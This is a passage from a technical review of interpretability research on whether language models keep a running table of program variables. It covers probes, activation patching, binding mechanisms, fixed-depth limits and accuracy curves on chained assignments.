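Chen and colleagues have further evidence that late layers replace the right answer. They used the logit lens on 84 Overprocessed programs that ended in a wrong digit, and in 82 of them they found a layer after which the wrong digit stayed ahead. That layer was among the last six in 65 of the 82. Attention contributed more to the change than the MLP did in 53 of the 82. Removing attention's contribution along the direction that separates the wrong digit from the right one corrected 17 percent of those 53, while removing a random direction corrected none. The random direction is a weak control because, in thousands of dimensions, it will overlap very little with anything the model uses. The responsible component also varies, with the MLP responsible more often than attention in the Llama and DeepSeek-Coder models for which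 the logit lens was reliable.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) also traces errors to a late MLP, in a counting task. When asked how often "apple" occurs in a list that repeats the word ten times, Llama-3.2-1B answers 8. The MLP in layer 14 introduces the 8, and disabling it changes the answer. Probes decoded the count almost perfectly before and after that layer, but the count in these lists equals their length, so the probes may have decoded the length instead. Just before the MLP, the top number in the logit lens is also 12 rather than 10. The case therefore resembles an Overprocessed program less than the probe scores suggest.

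### How well the stripped prompt tests Readiness

CSD might fail simply because a question about a variable with no code before it is unusual input. Chen and colleagues checked this by leaving the code in the prompt and blocking attention from the question to the code from a chosen layer on. Accuracy by layer closely followed the CSD results, with an average correlation of 0.978. With three other wordings of the stripped prompt, the average correlation was 0.971. The general pattern across layers is therefore unlikely to come from one odd prompt. These checks are weaker evidence about results on individual programs, which the four outcomes depend on. Two accuracy curves can correlate perfectly even if one is always half as high as the other, and the two methods could be right about different programs at the same layer.

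The model can also answer correctly without reaching Readiness. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B never reached this joint landmark on 8,255 programs, but it answered 1,460 of them (17.7 percent) correctly. Guessing evenly among ten digits would give 10 percent. Chen and colleagues found that CSD at the last layer gave the right digit for only 28.4 percent of those 1,460 programs. They suggest that some answers depend on the code remaining in view.

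Their formula points to another cause of the mismatch at the last layer. No transformer layers remain after that point, so the missing code can't affect the patched scores. Before the baseline is subtracted, they equal the model's scores on the original prompt. The mismatch must therefore come from the subtraction or from the eleventh class. Programs whose answer is 1 are especially likely to be affected, because the question alone favours 1 and the subtraction therefore lowers its score the most. Without the subtraction, Availability still came before Readiness in all 16 models, but the joint landmarks and the shares of the four outcomes changed. The order of the two stages is thus better supported than the exact outcome rates.

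The results cover only single-digit answers, apart from the two-digit pilot, and both methods read only the last token. In Abdelsalam and colleagues' experiments, the last token had its greatest influence in late layers, while a few tokens inside the code mattered in middle layers. If the model computed a value at one of those code tokens, the value would count as neither available nor ready until attention moved it to the last token.

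## Whether a model keeps a running table of variables

A Python interpreter keeps a table of variables and updates it after every line. A language model reading the same program could do something similar by rebuilding the full program state at the end of each line. It could also store only links, such as "`m` is a copy of `k`", and follow them once a query asks for a value. Take this program:

```
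k = 2
p = 7
m = k
r = p
#m:
```

If the model keeps a running table, the hidden state at the end of line 4 contains all four values. If it stores links, it looks up `m`, then `k`, then the 2 only after it has read `#m:`. The two hypotheses predict different results:

| Test | Running table | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the end of line 4 | finds `k`, `p`, `m` and `r` | finds little beyond the line just read |
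| Probe for the distractor `r` | works as well as for `m` | finds no value, because nobody asked for `r` |
| Patch in the end of line 4 from a program with `k = 3` | the answer becomes 3 | the answer stays 2 |

A transformer can't overwrite its earlier hidden states, so it would keep a running table by writing a new copy at the end of each line and leaving the older copies in place. The last row assumes that the model answers from the newest copy.

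### The probe at the newlines

Wu and colleagues looked for a running table of variables with their newline probes. Their 12-layer model answers nearly every program correctly, but the best probe, at layer 6, recovered only 30.87 percent of assigned variables and 8.90 percent of whole states. They conclude that the model doesn't keep a complete, linearly decodable program state at any single position, and suggest that it tracks only the bindings it needs.

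The first two lines could account for the entire 8.90 percent. If all 16 newlines count equally, getting every state after line 1 right would contribute 6.25 points. Getting 42 percent of the states after line 2 right would contribute the other 2.65, even if every later state were wrong. The published scores suggest that short states were easier, though they don't prove that the split was this extreme. If the probe had recovered 30.87 percent of variables at every line, with independent errors, it would have got only 2.8 percent of whole states right.

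These early successes don't require the model to link names to numbers. After line 1 the state is one name and one digit, so a probe only needs to detect which letter and which digit have appeared. The same is often true after line 2, because the generator makes line 2 a copy about 70 percent of the time. The only variable it can copy is the one from line 1, so both variables then have the same value. A probe that got just those states and all the states after line 1 right would score 10.6 percent, which is more than the actual probe achieved.

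The score per variable, 30.87 percent, is also low enough that a model could reach it without keeping a table. If each line assigns a new variable, the 16 newlines have 1 + 2 + ... + 16 = 136 values to recover. A probe that recovered only the newest value at each newline would get 16 of them, or 12 percent. Guessing 22 percent of the others correctly would raise the score to 30.87 percent, which is plausible because many variables in a program share a value.

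### How a number travels to the answer

Patching gave much clearer results. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the lines that matter are:

```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The researchers patched in hidden states from a copy of the program with a different digit in place of the 8. The successful patches followed the chain of assignments. The number was at the `8` in the first of these lines, then at the `b` to the right of the equals sign in the second, then at the `q` in the third. It then reached the `z` in the query, where patching worked at layer 10, and finally the colon.

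Wu and colleagues also patched single attention heads, the separate units within a layer that each move information between tokens. They left out programs with the answer in the first two lines.

| Movement of the number | Main attention heads |
|---|---|
| First step along the chain | head 5 in layer 6 and, less strongly, head 7 in layer 7 |
| Second and third steps | head 2 in layer 7, head 3 in layer 8 and head 4 in layer 9 |
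| To the final colon | heads 2, 3 and 7 in layer 11 |

Head 3 in layer 8 takes part in both the second and third steps, so the model probably represents the number in a similar way at each stop.

When a program's answer is on line 1, the number usually moves directly to the colon in the first layer, without passing through the chain of links. Patching the colon at layer 2 changes the answer in more than 80 percent of such programs. This is the early-line rule that the model learned at the start of training, and it doesn't involve a table either.

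The `2` token in `k = 2` records the name `k` as well as its own value, and the model uses both. Wu and colleagues trained one classifier to predict the number, which selected ten components, and another to predict the name on the left of the equals sign, which selected 26. Swapping the name components changed the answer as intended in 87.08 percent of cases, compared with 92.17 percent for the number components.

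*Assign and Add* (2026) describes the same kind of label in a small transformer that adds the values of two variables. After the first layer, the token for each constant contains a transformed copy of its variable's embedding. The second layer can find the right constant by matching that copy against the variable named in the sum.

### A table spread over the lines

Wu and colleagues' patching results don't fit well with their suggestion that the model tracks only the relevant variables. The `b` in `q = b` comes before the query and can't attend to it. Yet by layers 7 and 8 its hidden state contains the value 8, so the model has computed the value of `q` before seeing the query. It must do much the same on distractor lines, unless it can tell from the program which variables are unlikely to be queried. It might partly be able to, since the generator is more likely to query long chains.

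The results therefore fit a third arrangement, in which the last token before each newline holds the value of the variable assigned on that line. Together these values form a table, but no single hidden state contains all of it. Answering the query only requires finding the right line. A probe that reads one newline at a time would miss this table even if the table were complete.

We don't know how complete the table is. In programs with three or four steps, patching worked less well at tokens further along the chain, so the model may do some of the computation only when it reads the query. Patching the queried chain also doesn't directly test how the model handles the other lines. Changing a distractor's value wouldn't help, because it shouldn't change the answer under any of these hypotheses. A better test would be to train the number classifier on the right-hand tokens of distractor lines,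 or to keep the program and its patched state but change which variable the query names.

The training task also limits what we can conclude from the failed newline probe. Wu and colleagues trained the model to predict every token of the program, but the names and digits in the assignments are random, so only the answer requires the model to know a variable's value. Training rewards the model for keeping each value easy to find, because the query could name almost any variable, but it never rewards collecting all the values in one vector, because each program has only one query.

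Keeping an up-to-date state was more useful for the robot model that Jin and Rinard trained. It wrote programs that had to reach a given final grid, so the right next command depended on where the robot was. Over the second half of training, the accuracy of linear probes for the robot's state rose closely with the share of correct programs the model wrote, with an R² of 0.90. The probes tested for only three facts about one robot, far less to store than sixteen variables. They also used hidden states averaged over all layers, so the result doesn't show which layers hold the state.

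### Links in pretrained models

Models trained on ordinary text also link names to values, a process known as binding. Wu and colleagues review several studies of it. Davies and colleagues found that LLaMA-13B retrieves variables' values using nine attention heads and one MLP at the last token. Feng and Steinhardt found that Pythia and LLaMA models add matching vectors, called binding IDs, to a name and its attribute. A model can then answer a question about the name by finding the attribute with the same ID.

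Models may use more than one kind of link, and *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three. A positional link records where in the list a pair occurred. A lexical link goes through the name in the question. A reflexive link is a pointer that comes from the answer token and leads back to it. The paper proposes lexical and reflexive links because finding pairs by position becomes unreliable as the number of pairs grows.

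A set of links can contain as much information as a table. In another study that Wu and colleagues review, Feng and colleagues used the similarity between binding vectors to work out which person had which occupation. The vectors belonged to different tokens, so a probe limited to one token could have missed the connection. These studies mostly concern facts that stay the same, whereas a program's state changes as the program runs.

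### What happens when the state changes

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, test the two hypotheses against each other in four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. An instruction to swap the contents of R and S follows, and then a question about what Box R contains. A model with a running table would record the new contents right after the swap. A model that relies on links could keep the sock at its original position in the text, store a link from R to that position, and retrieve the sock when asked.

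The patching experiments support the links over a running table. In later layers, the sock's identity moved directly from its first mention to the answer, without passing through the boxes. Information about the boxes moved through the swap sentence to the final colon. Patching that colon had a stronger effect than patching the full stop after the swap, where we would expect an updated table.

Oh and Demberg also identified attention heads in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that determine which position the model reads from. When they copied only these heads' attention patterns from a prompt that listed the boxes in a different order, the score of the rabbit, which was at the position indicated by the other prompt, rose by 6.79. When the other prompt kept the order but replaced the sock with an egg, the egg's score rose by only 0.26. The heads therefore pass on a position, and the model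 retrieves the object found there.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used longer stories about seven boxes, with up to twelve operations that add, remove or move objects. They trained probes on the last token of the question in CodeLlama-13B. A "global" probe predicted which box an object was in, and a "local" probe predicted only whether it was in the box being asked about. For objects mentioned in the story, global probes stayed below 30 percent accuracy (guessing gives about 12 percent). Local probes came close to 90 percent (guessing gives about 50 percent). Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

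The last token is a harsh place to look for a full table, because the model already knows which box it needs. Tang and colleagues therefore also probed the box number in every operation, to see whether it carried that box's current contents:

| Probe | Model | Share of the box's objects found | Share of the probe's finds that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each operation | CodeLlama-13B | 29% | 13% |
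| After each operation | Llama-3.1-70B | 51% | 15% |
| At the end of the question | CodeLlama-13B | 63% | 57% |

This is close to a line-by-line test, and it is evidence against both a full table and a smaller one that covers only the box just changed. But the probes after each operation read only the last layer, while Wu and colleagues found their toy model's values in the middle layers. Neither model was reliable at the task in the format used for probing. On questions about non-empty boxes, CodeLlama-13B listed the exact contents at most 28.5 percent of the time, whatever the number of operations. A more capable model might represent the contents more accurately.

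The models' mistakes are further evidence against a table. Tang and colleagues found that when a story removes an object, the models mark the object itself as removed, regardless of the box. They then wrote stories in which a hat is in Box 3 and an instruction says to remove the hat from Box 0, which should have no effect. CodeLlama-13B left the hat out of Box 3 in 84 percent of these stories, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49 percent. When Tang and colleagues erased the mark in the failed cases, the models included the hat in Box 3 in 66 and 59 percent of them, respectively. A model that looked up the hat's current box before removing it wouldn't make this mistake.

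Models make a different mistake with variables that change repeatedly. In an experiment in *When Context Changes* (2026), 331 of 333 wrong answers were old values of the right variable, and the other two were values of something else in the text. We would expect this if the model finds the right name but follows the wrong link from it. But a table that had missed an update would also give an old value, so these errors fit both hypotheses.

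In all these stories, the answer is a word in the text. Tang and colleagues suggest that this may be why the models don't update anything as they read, since they can always retrieve the object later. They can't retrieve the 5 that results from `b = a + 3`, because it isn't in the text. A model that stores only links would have to postpone the addition until it is asked for `b`.

### Values that nobody asks for

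Kudo and colleagues' Level 4 problems contain a calculated value that the answer doesn't need, as in `A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ?`. The best probes for Qwen2.5-7B reached these scores:

| Examples in the prompt | Variable | While reading the problem | While writing the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same layout | `B`, needed | 47.7% | 100% |
| Same layout | `C`, distractor | 43.7% | 23.7% |
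| Random layouts | `B`, needed | 49.4% | 100% |
| Random layouts | `C`, distractor | 43.3% | 28.1% |

While the model reads, a probe can decode the distractor almost as easily as the variable the model needs. Kudo and colleagues see the low score for `C` as a sign that the model may skip unnecessary calculations, but the score for `B` is nearly as low. Both scores are also within the range a probe could reach by adding the digits itself.

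The scores for the written steps are more informative. The model writes out the value of `B` but never mentions `C`, so the 100 percent score for `B` is expected. A running table would include `C` even if the model never wrote about it, but no probe recovered its value at those steps more than 28.1 percent of the time. The original design had a weakness, since its examples always showed that the third equation was irrelevant. The random layouts address this by using 50 varied examples, and the scores barely changed.

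A transformer may not learn to keep a table of variables even when its training task calls for one. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on Python sessions that shuffle the values of five variables over 64 commands. Print statements revealed part of the state after every command, or only after every second, third or fourth one. The model predicted the printed values less accurately when there were fewer print statements. When each command could rearrange all five variables at once, the model didn't learn the task.

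Siems and colleagues also trained a recurrent network called DeltaNet, which updates a fixed-size memory at every token. One version learned the five-variable task and kept working on sessions longer than those in training. Restricting the updates of one head in layer 12 sharply reduced the network's accuracy, while restricting any other head in that layer had no effect. This network does keep something like a running table, which it needs because, unlike a transformer, it can't go back to earlier tokens.

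Some transformers use a method between the two. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studied language models trained or fine-tuned to work out the order of objects after a series of swaps. Each model learned one of two methods, both built on an associative scan, which merges neighbouring swaps into larger rearrangements and then merges those. A model working this way can hold the combined effect of several steps without holding the state after each one.

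### Probes on ordinary code

Few studies have probed pretrained code models for the values of variables line by line. Chen and colleagues probe 16 pretrained models on Python, but only for the final answer and only at the last token. Kudo and colleagues probe at every token, but they use equations instead of code. Tang and colleagues probe after each operation in stories about boxes. Other recent work looks for properties other than variable values. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), for instance, trains linear probes for properties of a program while an AI agent edits it. It is therefore an open question whether a large code model keeps a running table of variables while reading real code.

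The nearest evidence from real code concerns variable roles. In October 2026, *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* reported on probes for eleven roles in five pretrained models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. In `total += latest`, the role of `total` is to accumulate values. To test whether the probes respond to what a variable does, the researchers edited programs so that a variable lost its role, then checked whether the probe gave the original a higher score than the edited version. The result depended on where the probe read:

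| Position | Original scored higher |
|---|---|
| The variable's own name in the statement | 50–59% |
| The end of the statement | 79–92% |
| An extra mention of the variable, added after the statement | 86–92% |

These ranges cover the five models at one of the four layers tested. Probes at the name score near chance because the model often reads the name before the code that determines the variable's role. By the end of the statement, the hidden state reflects what the statement does to the variable. Pretrained models thus collect some information about variables at the ends of statements, where probes found little in Wu and colleagues' toy model.

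The probes were better at ranking programs than at classifying them individually. They still assigned the old role to 68 to 71 percent of the edited programs. A classifier given only the text of the code also ranked 75 percent of the pairs correctly, so part of the signal may come from familiar wording.

Even a perfect role probe would not show whether a model tracks values. As `latest` takes the values 3, 4 and 2, `total` goes from 0 to 3, 7 and 9, but its role stays the same. A model can recognise from the text that `total` is a running sum without calculating any of those numbers.

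## How many dependent steps a fixed number of layers allows

A dependent step is an operation that needs the result of an earlier one. Updating a table of variables and following a chain of links both take dependent steps. A model that answers immediately has to perform all of them within a fixed number of layers. The number it can perform depends largely on whether it takes the steps one at a time or combines them.

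### Each new value lands a layer deeper

In this program, `x` holds 2, 5, 10 and then 9:

```
x = 2
x = x + 3
x = x * 2
x = x - 1
```

Suppose the first layer only gathers the contents of each line, and every later layer can carry out one update. To compute the 5, the model has to read the 2 from the output of an earlier layer. To compute the 10 it needs the 5, so the 10 can appear one layer later at the earliest. The table shows what the last token of each line then holds:

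| After layer | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | add 3 | double | subtract 1 |
| 2 | 2 | **5** | double | subtract 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | **10** | subtract 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 10 | **9** |

A model with three layers would not compute the 9, and a model with 28 layers would fail on the 29th line of a longer program.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) describe this as a general limit in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*. They write an update as `s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)`, where `s_t` is the state after step `t` and `x_t` is the new input. Information in a transformer flows only from shallower to deeper layers, so `s_t` must be in a deeper layer than `s_{t-1}`. Running the same layers several times, as looped transformers do, adds depth, but each new state is still deeper than the last.

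A value that first appears in a deep layer is also harder to use. The 10 exists only after layer 3, so the first three layers can't use it at any later token. Mozer and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemma-2-9B worked out which kind of "bank" a story meant only in its deeper layers. The shallower layers at later tokens couldn't use that result, so the model made errors.

### Combining updates before knowing the value

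A model can avoid taking one step per layer if it can merge updates without knowing the value they apply to. Every line of the program above has the form `x = a*x + b`, if we treat `x = 2` as `x = 0*x + 2`. Two updates of this form merge into one:

```
first:   x -> a1*x + b1
second:  x -> a2*x + b2
merged:  x -> (a2*a1)*x + (a2*b1 + b2)
```

The merged update is again a pair of numbers, so the model can merge it with others in the same way. In each round, every line combines its own pair with one from further up:

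| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 2) | (1, 3) | (2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Round 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 5) | (2, 6) | (2, −1) |
| Round 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 5) | (0, 10) | (0, 9) |

After round 1, line 4 holds the combined effect of lines 3 and 4, which is `2*x - 1`. Round 2 combines this with the pair from line 2 to give 9. Each round doubles the number of lines a pair covers, so `n` updates take about log2(`n`) rounds, which is 4 rounds for 16 updates and 7 for 100.

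After round 1, line 3 holds `2*x + 6`, which is correct for any starting value but isn't a runtime value. A probe trained to find the runtime value 10 there could therefore fail even though the model has already done much of the computation.

A round doesn't have to correspond to one layer. Multiplying coefficients may take several layers, and a layer with many attention heads might merge more than two updates at once.

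Updates that swap variables also merge:

```
a, b = b, a
b, c = c, b
a, b = b, a
a, c = c, a
```

Lines 1 and 2 move the values of `b`, `c` and `a` into `a`, `b` and `c`. Lines 3 and 4 then move the values of `c`, `a` and `b` into `a`, `b` and `c`. Combining the two rearrangements returns every value to its original variable, and a model could work this out without knowing any of the values. The combined rearrangement is itself one of the possible orders, of which there are only 6 for three variables and 120 for five, so it takes no more room to store than a single rearrangement.

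Branches that depend on the current value are harder to merge. Take the update `x = x * 2 if x < 5 else x - 3`. It has two cases, and applying it twice to a whole number gives four:

| Starting value | After two updates |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | `4*x` |
| 3 or 4 | `2*x - 3` |
| 5, 6 or 7 | `2*x - 6` |
| 8 or more | `x - 6` |

A third update splits each of these cases in two again. A model that doesn't yet have the value of `x` would have to track every case. If `x` is always a single digit, the model can instead store each update as a list of ten results, one for each possible value of `x`, and merge two such lists into another list of ten. But two digits that affect each other need a list of 100 entries, and five need 100,000. Tests with one single-digit variable may therefore make branches look easier than they are in ordinary code.

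### What fixed depth rules out

Complexity theory makes these limits precise using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Two classes of problem matter for state tracking, and in both the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length `n`:

- **TC0** contains problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input is. A gate can read any number of inputs and check whether more than half of them are 1, so these circuits can count.
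- **NC1** contains problems that circuits can solve if their depth grows in proportion to log `n`, with each gate reading only two inputs.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier proof that a TC0 circuit can reproduce any single forward pass of a transformer. The proof assumes that the transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores numbers with about log `n` bits. It holds regardless of how the model was trained.

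Suppose a program rearranges five variables `n` times. Finding their final order is NC1-complete, meaning any problem in NC1 can be converted into this one. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it for every `n`. Complexity theorists widely believe that the two classes differ, but this remains unproven, as *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) points out.

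A fixed depth is enough to track swaps among three variables. Li and colleagues describe a method that needs only counting. It tracks whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, and it counts rotations of all three variables modulo 3. A fixed depth is also enough for four variables, though the method is more complicated.

The result for five variables concerns what happens as `n` grows. It doesn't rule out a 28-layer model that handles 50 rearrangements, because a large enough network can solve the problem for any particular `n`.

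A model can compute much more if its number of layers can grow with the input. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that layers in proportion to the logarithm of the input length are enough to recognise any regular language, which covers tracking any state that has a fixed number of possible values. They also cite a proof by Fagnou and colleagues that one entity-tracking task with `n` changes needs log `n` + 1 layers.

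### Solutions that training may not find

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them, as Mozer and colleagues stress. He and colleagues trained small transformers to track the 60 orders of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The models received the correct running result as a training target at every position, and they had to give it without writing out steps:

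| Layers | Steps tracked correctly | Steps per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | 4 |
| 4 | about 30 | 7.5 |
| 8 | about 110 | 14 |

The models tracked several updates per layer, so they must have combined updates. If each added layer doubled the number of steps a model could track, going from two layers to four would raise it from 8 to 32, close to the measured 30, and eight layers would raise it to 512. The eight-layer model could not track even the 128 steps of the longest inputs, so the number grew more slowly than doubling with each layer.

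The same study includes a task with 60 states that does have a fixed-depth solution. On inputs of 128 steps, four-layer models were right only a quarter of the time. They had learned the part of the answer that depends on counts, which narrows the 60 states to four, and chose at random among those four.

Pretrained models can fail well before the theoretical limit matters. He et al. gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters similar problems stated in words, each taking 4 to 16 steps. No model scored above 3 percent when answering without writing out the steps. The models did just as badly on a version equivalent to adding numbers modulo 60, which a fixed-depth circuit can do.

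Merging can also be impractical because the updates are large. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on facts about invented people, then asked questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". Each relation to follow is called a hop. On the larger of their two datasets, 20,000 training questions were enough for two hops, but three hops took 10 times as many and four took 100 times as many. When the first two relations in the four-hop questions were always the same, the original 20,000 were enough. The need for more training questions therefore came mainly from the number of possible combinations of relations.

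Probes found the intermediate people in successively deeper layers, and the number of layers required grew linearly with the number of hops. Yao and colleagues prove a lower bound on depth, which suggests that this layer-by-layer lookup may be unavoidable. The table of digit results above gives an intuition for why, since merging "instructor" and "teacher" into one lookup in advance would take a table with an entry for every person.

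Yao and colleagues found that training on easy questions before hard ones greatly reduced the data required. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves a related result for a transformer trained in stages on a different task. Each stage trains one more layer, which doubles the number of hops covered, so about 1 + log2(`k`) layers are enough for `k` hops.

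### How trained models combine rearrangements

To find out which method models learn, Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements for three objects and for five. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, to give the order of the objects after every rearrangement. Applying one rearrangement per layer would cover only the first 12, while repeatedly merging rearrangements in pairs would cover all 100 in seven rounds.

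Some models learned an associative algorithm, which relies on merging alone. Others learned a parity-associative algorithm. In early layers, these models work out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even (the parity). This rules out half of the possible orders, and the models use merging to choose among the rest.

Probes can distinguish these methods from step-by-step updating. If the model takes one step per layer, a probe for the current order should be right at 5 of the 100 positions after layer 5 and at 7 after layer 7. With ideal merging, it should be right at 32 positions after layer 5 and at all 100 after layer 7. The measured accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth in every model. A second probe, for parity, distinguishes the two merging algorithms. It succeeded from early layers on in the parity-associative models, but only at the last layer or not at all in the associative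 ones.

In the patching test, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original hidden states from the start up to a chosen position at one layer. The stretch they had to restore to recover the original answer grew exponentially with depth, as expected in a model that merges, where information about the beginning moves towards the end in ever larger jumps. The parity-associative models also had a middle region where restoring the states recovered only part of the answer. There, the predicted order had the wrong parity because the early layers had already passed on the parity of the changed sequence.

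Probing and patching always placed a model in the same group, and attention patterns supported the division. With three objects, the top head in a parity-associative model attended more to odd rearrangements than to even ones at 90 percent of sequence lengths, whereas no head in an associative model did so at more than about 3 percent.

Model size made little difference to which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two. Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and towards the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. The associative models generally did better on longer sequences. In one experiment that gradually increased sequence length, they could go from 25 rearrangements to 50 without further training, but the parity-associative models couldn't.

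Li and colleagues found no model that took one step per layer, and none that used the fixed-depth method that exists for three objects. They note that each algorithm would produce these patterns, but other mechanisms might too. The models were also trained to predict the right order at every position, a target that ordinary code rarely provides, so the results don't show whether a pretrained code model merges updates.

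### Counting instead of tracking

A model that has lost track of the exact state may still know something about it. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained transformers with three or four layers on sequences of 100 rearrangements. The models were exact for the first few steps. After that, they usually identified a class of possible states correctly and guessed within it. The mathematical name for such a class is a coset. If a class has `f` equally likely members, a model that knows only the class should name the right state 1/`f` of the time:

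| Task | Possible orders | Orders per class | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy within the right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three objects | 6 | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% |
| Four objects, even rearrangements only | 12 | 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Four objects | 24 | 12 | 8.3% | 8.3–8.4% |
| Five objects | 120 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% |

For three, four or five objects with all rearrangements allowed, the class is the parity. Shuffling the earlier inputs barely changed the models' predictions, as we would expect if they relied on counts. Linear probes recovered the class from the hidden states but were close to chance at identifying the correct member of that class. With a different training recipe, however, 5 of 21 runs tracked finer classes, including some that depend on the order of the inputs.

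Longer training helped little. After five million updates on four objects, a transformer tracked only the first nine steps exactly, even though a fixed-depth solution exists. Recurrent networks went through kinds of classes that never appeared in the transformers, and some of them reached exact tracking.

Accuracy above chance can therefore be misleading in tests of program execution. If a program keeps swapping the values of three variables, two at a time, and a model gives the right final order a third of the time, that is twice the rate of guessing among six orders. But the model may have tracked only whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which narrows the six orders to three, and then guessed.

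### Thirteen assignments in twelve layers

The 12-layer model of Wu and colleagues was trained on chains of at most four assignments, but it can follow chains of 13 when the answer is below the first two lines. One hop per layer can't explain this. Moving the number from the first assignment to the last would take 12 hops, which would leave no layers for moving it to the query and the final colon. Patching on shorter chains also showed that the number moves along the chain mainly in layers 6 to 9, so even fewer layers are available for the hops.

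The model might merge links in the chain. If `m = k` and `t = m`, then `t` is a copy of `k`, and a model can work this out before it has computed the value of `k`. If each round of merging doubles the span covered, four rounds cover a chain of 16 assignments and would fit into four layers. But Wu and colleagues traced the number only through chains of up to four assignments. On a chain of four, doubling takes two rounds and following one link at a time takes three, a difference too small to show which method the model uses.

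Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, found another way for a model to follow several assignments per layer. Pretrained models normally follow only a few lines of similar chains. By training 65,537 added parameters at one layer of Qwen3-8B and leaving its original weights unchanged, they raised accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5 to 99 percent.

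Jin and colleagues then probed 16-line chains to see how far down the lines the model could tell which chain each one belonged to. It could do this up to line 5 at layer 16 and up to line 16 by layer 22. Attention reached two lines up the chain at first and seven by the end. At each line, the model seems to collect the names of several earlier variables and use them to find lines further up. This process is less regular than doubling because attention spreads over several earlier lines instead of jumping to one exact position. When the researchers blocked attention from each line to the one directly above it in its chain, in layers 14 to 22, accuracy on chains of 6 to 12 lines fell to chance. The same block in later layers had almost no effect.

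Wu and colleagues' model might also work this way, but going from 4 assignments to 13 is still a large jump. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) describes models that follow 13 hops in six passes through the same layers, using facts stored in their weights. These models succeeded on chains at most three hops longer than the longest in training.

The test programs may have made the jump easier. Wu and colleagues don't state how long these programs were. If they had 16 lines, as in training, the answer in a chain of 13 assignments would have to be on line 3 or 4, because it was not on the first two lines and 12 more assignments must follow it. At most one later line could then lie outside the chain, so the answer would nearly always be the last digit in the program. Most variables would also hold the right value, so a lookup that landed on the wrong line would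 often still lead to it.

Two interleaved chains of 13 assignments each, with different digits, would rule out these shortcuts and use all 26 available letters. Redirecting one link in the middle of the queried chain to the other chain should then change the answer. Patching after each layer would show how the number moves along the chain. Under doubling, it should reach 2, 4, 8 and then all 13 assignments, while the mechanism in Qwen3-8B would suggest less regular progress. Retraining the model with fewer layers would also test for doubling, because losing one of the layers that trace the chain should then roughly halve the longest chain the model can handle.

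## Measured limits on straight-line code, calls and loops

To find out how many dependent steps a trained model can handle in practice, researchers lengthen programs one step at a time and plot the model's accuracy. The shape of the curve gives a first clue to why the model fails.

### Reading an accuracy curve

Suppose a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time and one mistake spoils the answer. If the errors are independent, the model gets all `n` steps right with probability 0.9^n, a steady loss per step. Another model might carry out four steps perfectly and have no layers left for a fifth, so its curve drops sharply. Both curves end at a guessing floor, because a model that has lost track of the value can still be right by luck:

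```
accuracy = s + (1 - s) * g
```

Here `s` is the share of programs the model works out, and `g` is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.1 for ten equally common digits.

| Steps | Steady loss | Steady loss with guessing | Four-step limit with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 91% | 100% |
| 2 | 81% | 83% | 100% |
| 4 | 66% | 69% | 100% |
| 8 | 43% | 49% | 10% |
| 16 | 19% | 27% | 10% |
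| 32 | 3% | 13% | 10% |

To check for a steady loss, we first correct accuracy for the 0.10 floor. At eight steps, the corrected accuracy is (0.49 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 0.43. If the loss is steady, each added step should multiply the corrected accuracy by the same number.

The number of steps a model can complete depends on the accuracy we require. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates the number of steps at which accuracy falls to `s` as ln(`s`) / ln(`p`), where `p` is the accuracy per step. At 0.9 per step, a model can complete two steps if we require 80 percent accuracy and six if we require 50 percent. At 0.99 per step, it can complete 68 steps if we require 50 percent.

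Accuracy curves can also be misleading. If half the programs exceed a model's limit at three steps and the other half at six, average accuracy falls in stages and may look like a gradual loss. Accuracy per step may also not be constant. When Sinha and colleagues had models report a running total turn by turn, accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

### Chained sums in 2024

An early study contains both a sharp drop and a more gradual one. In *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, Yijiong Yu tested chains such as this one, where the answer is 7:

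```
E = 6; D = E + 3; C = D - 7; B = C + 9; A = B - 4
```

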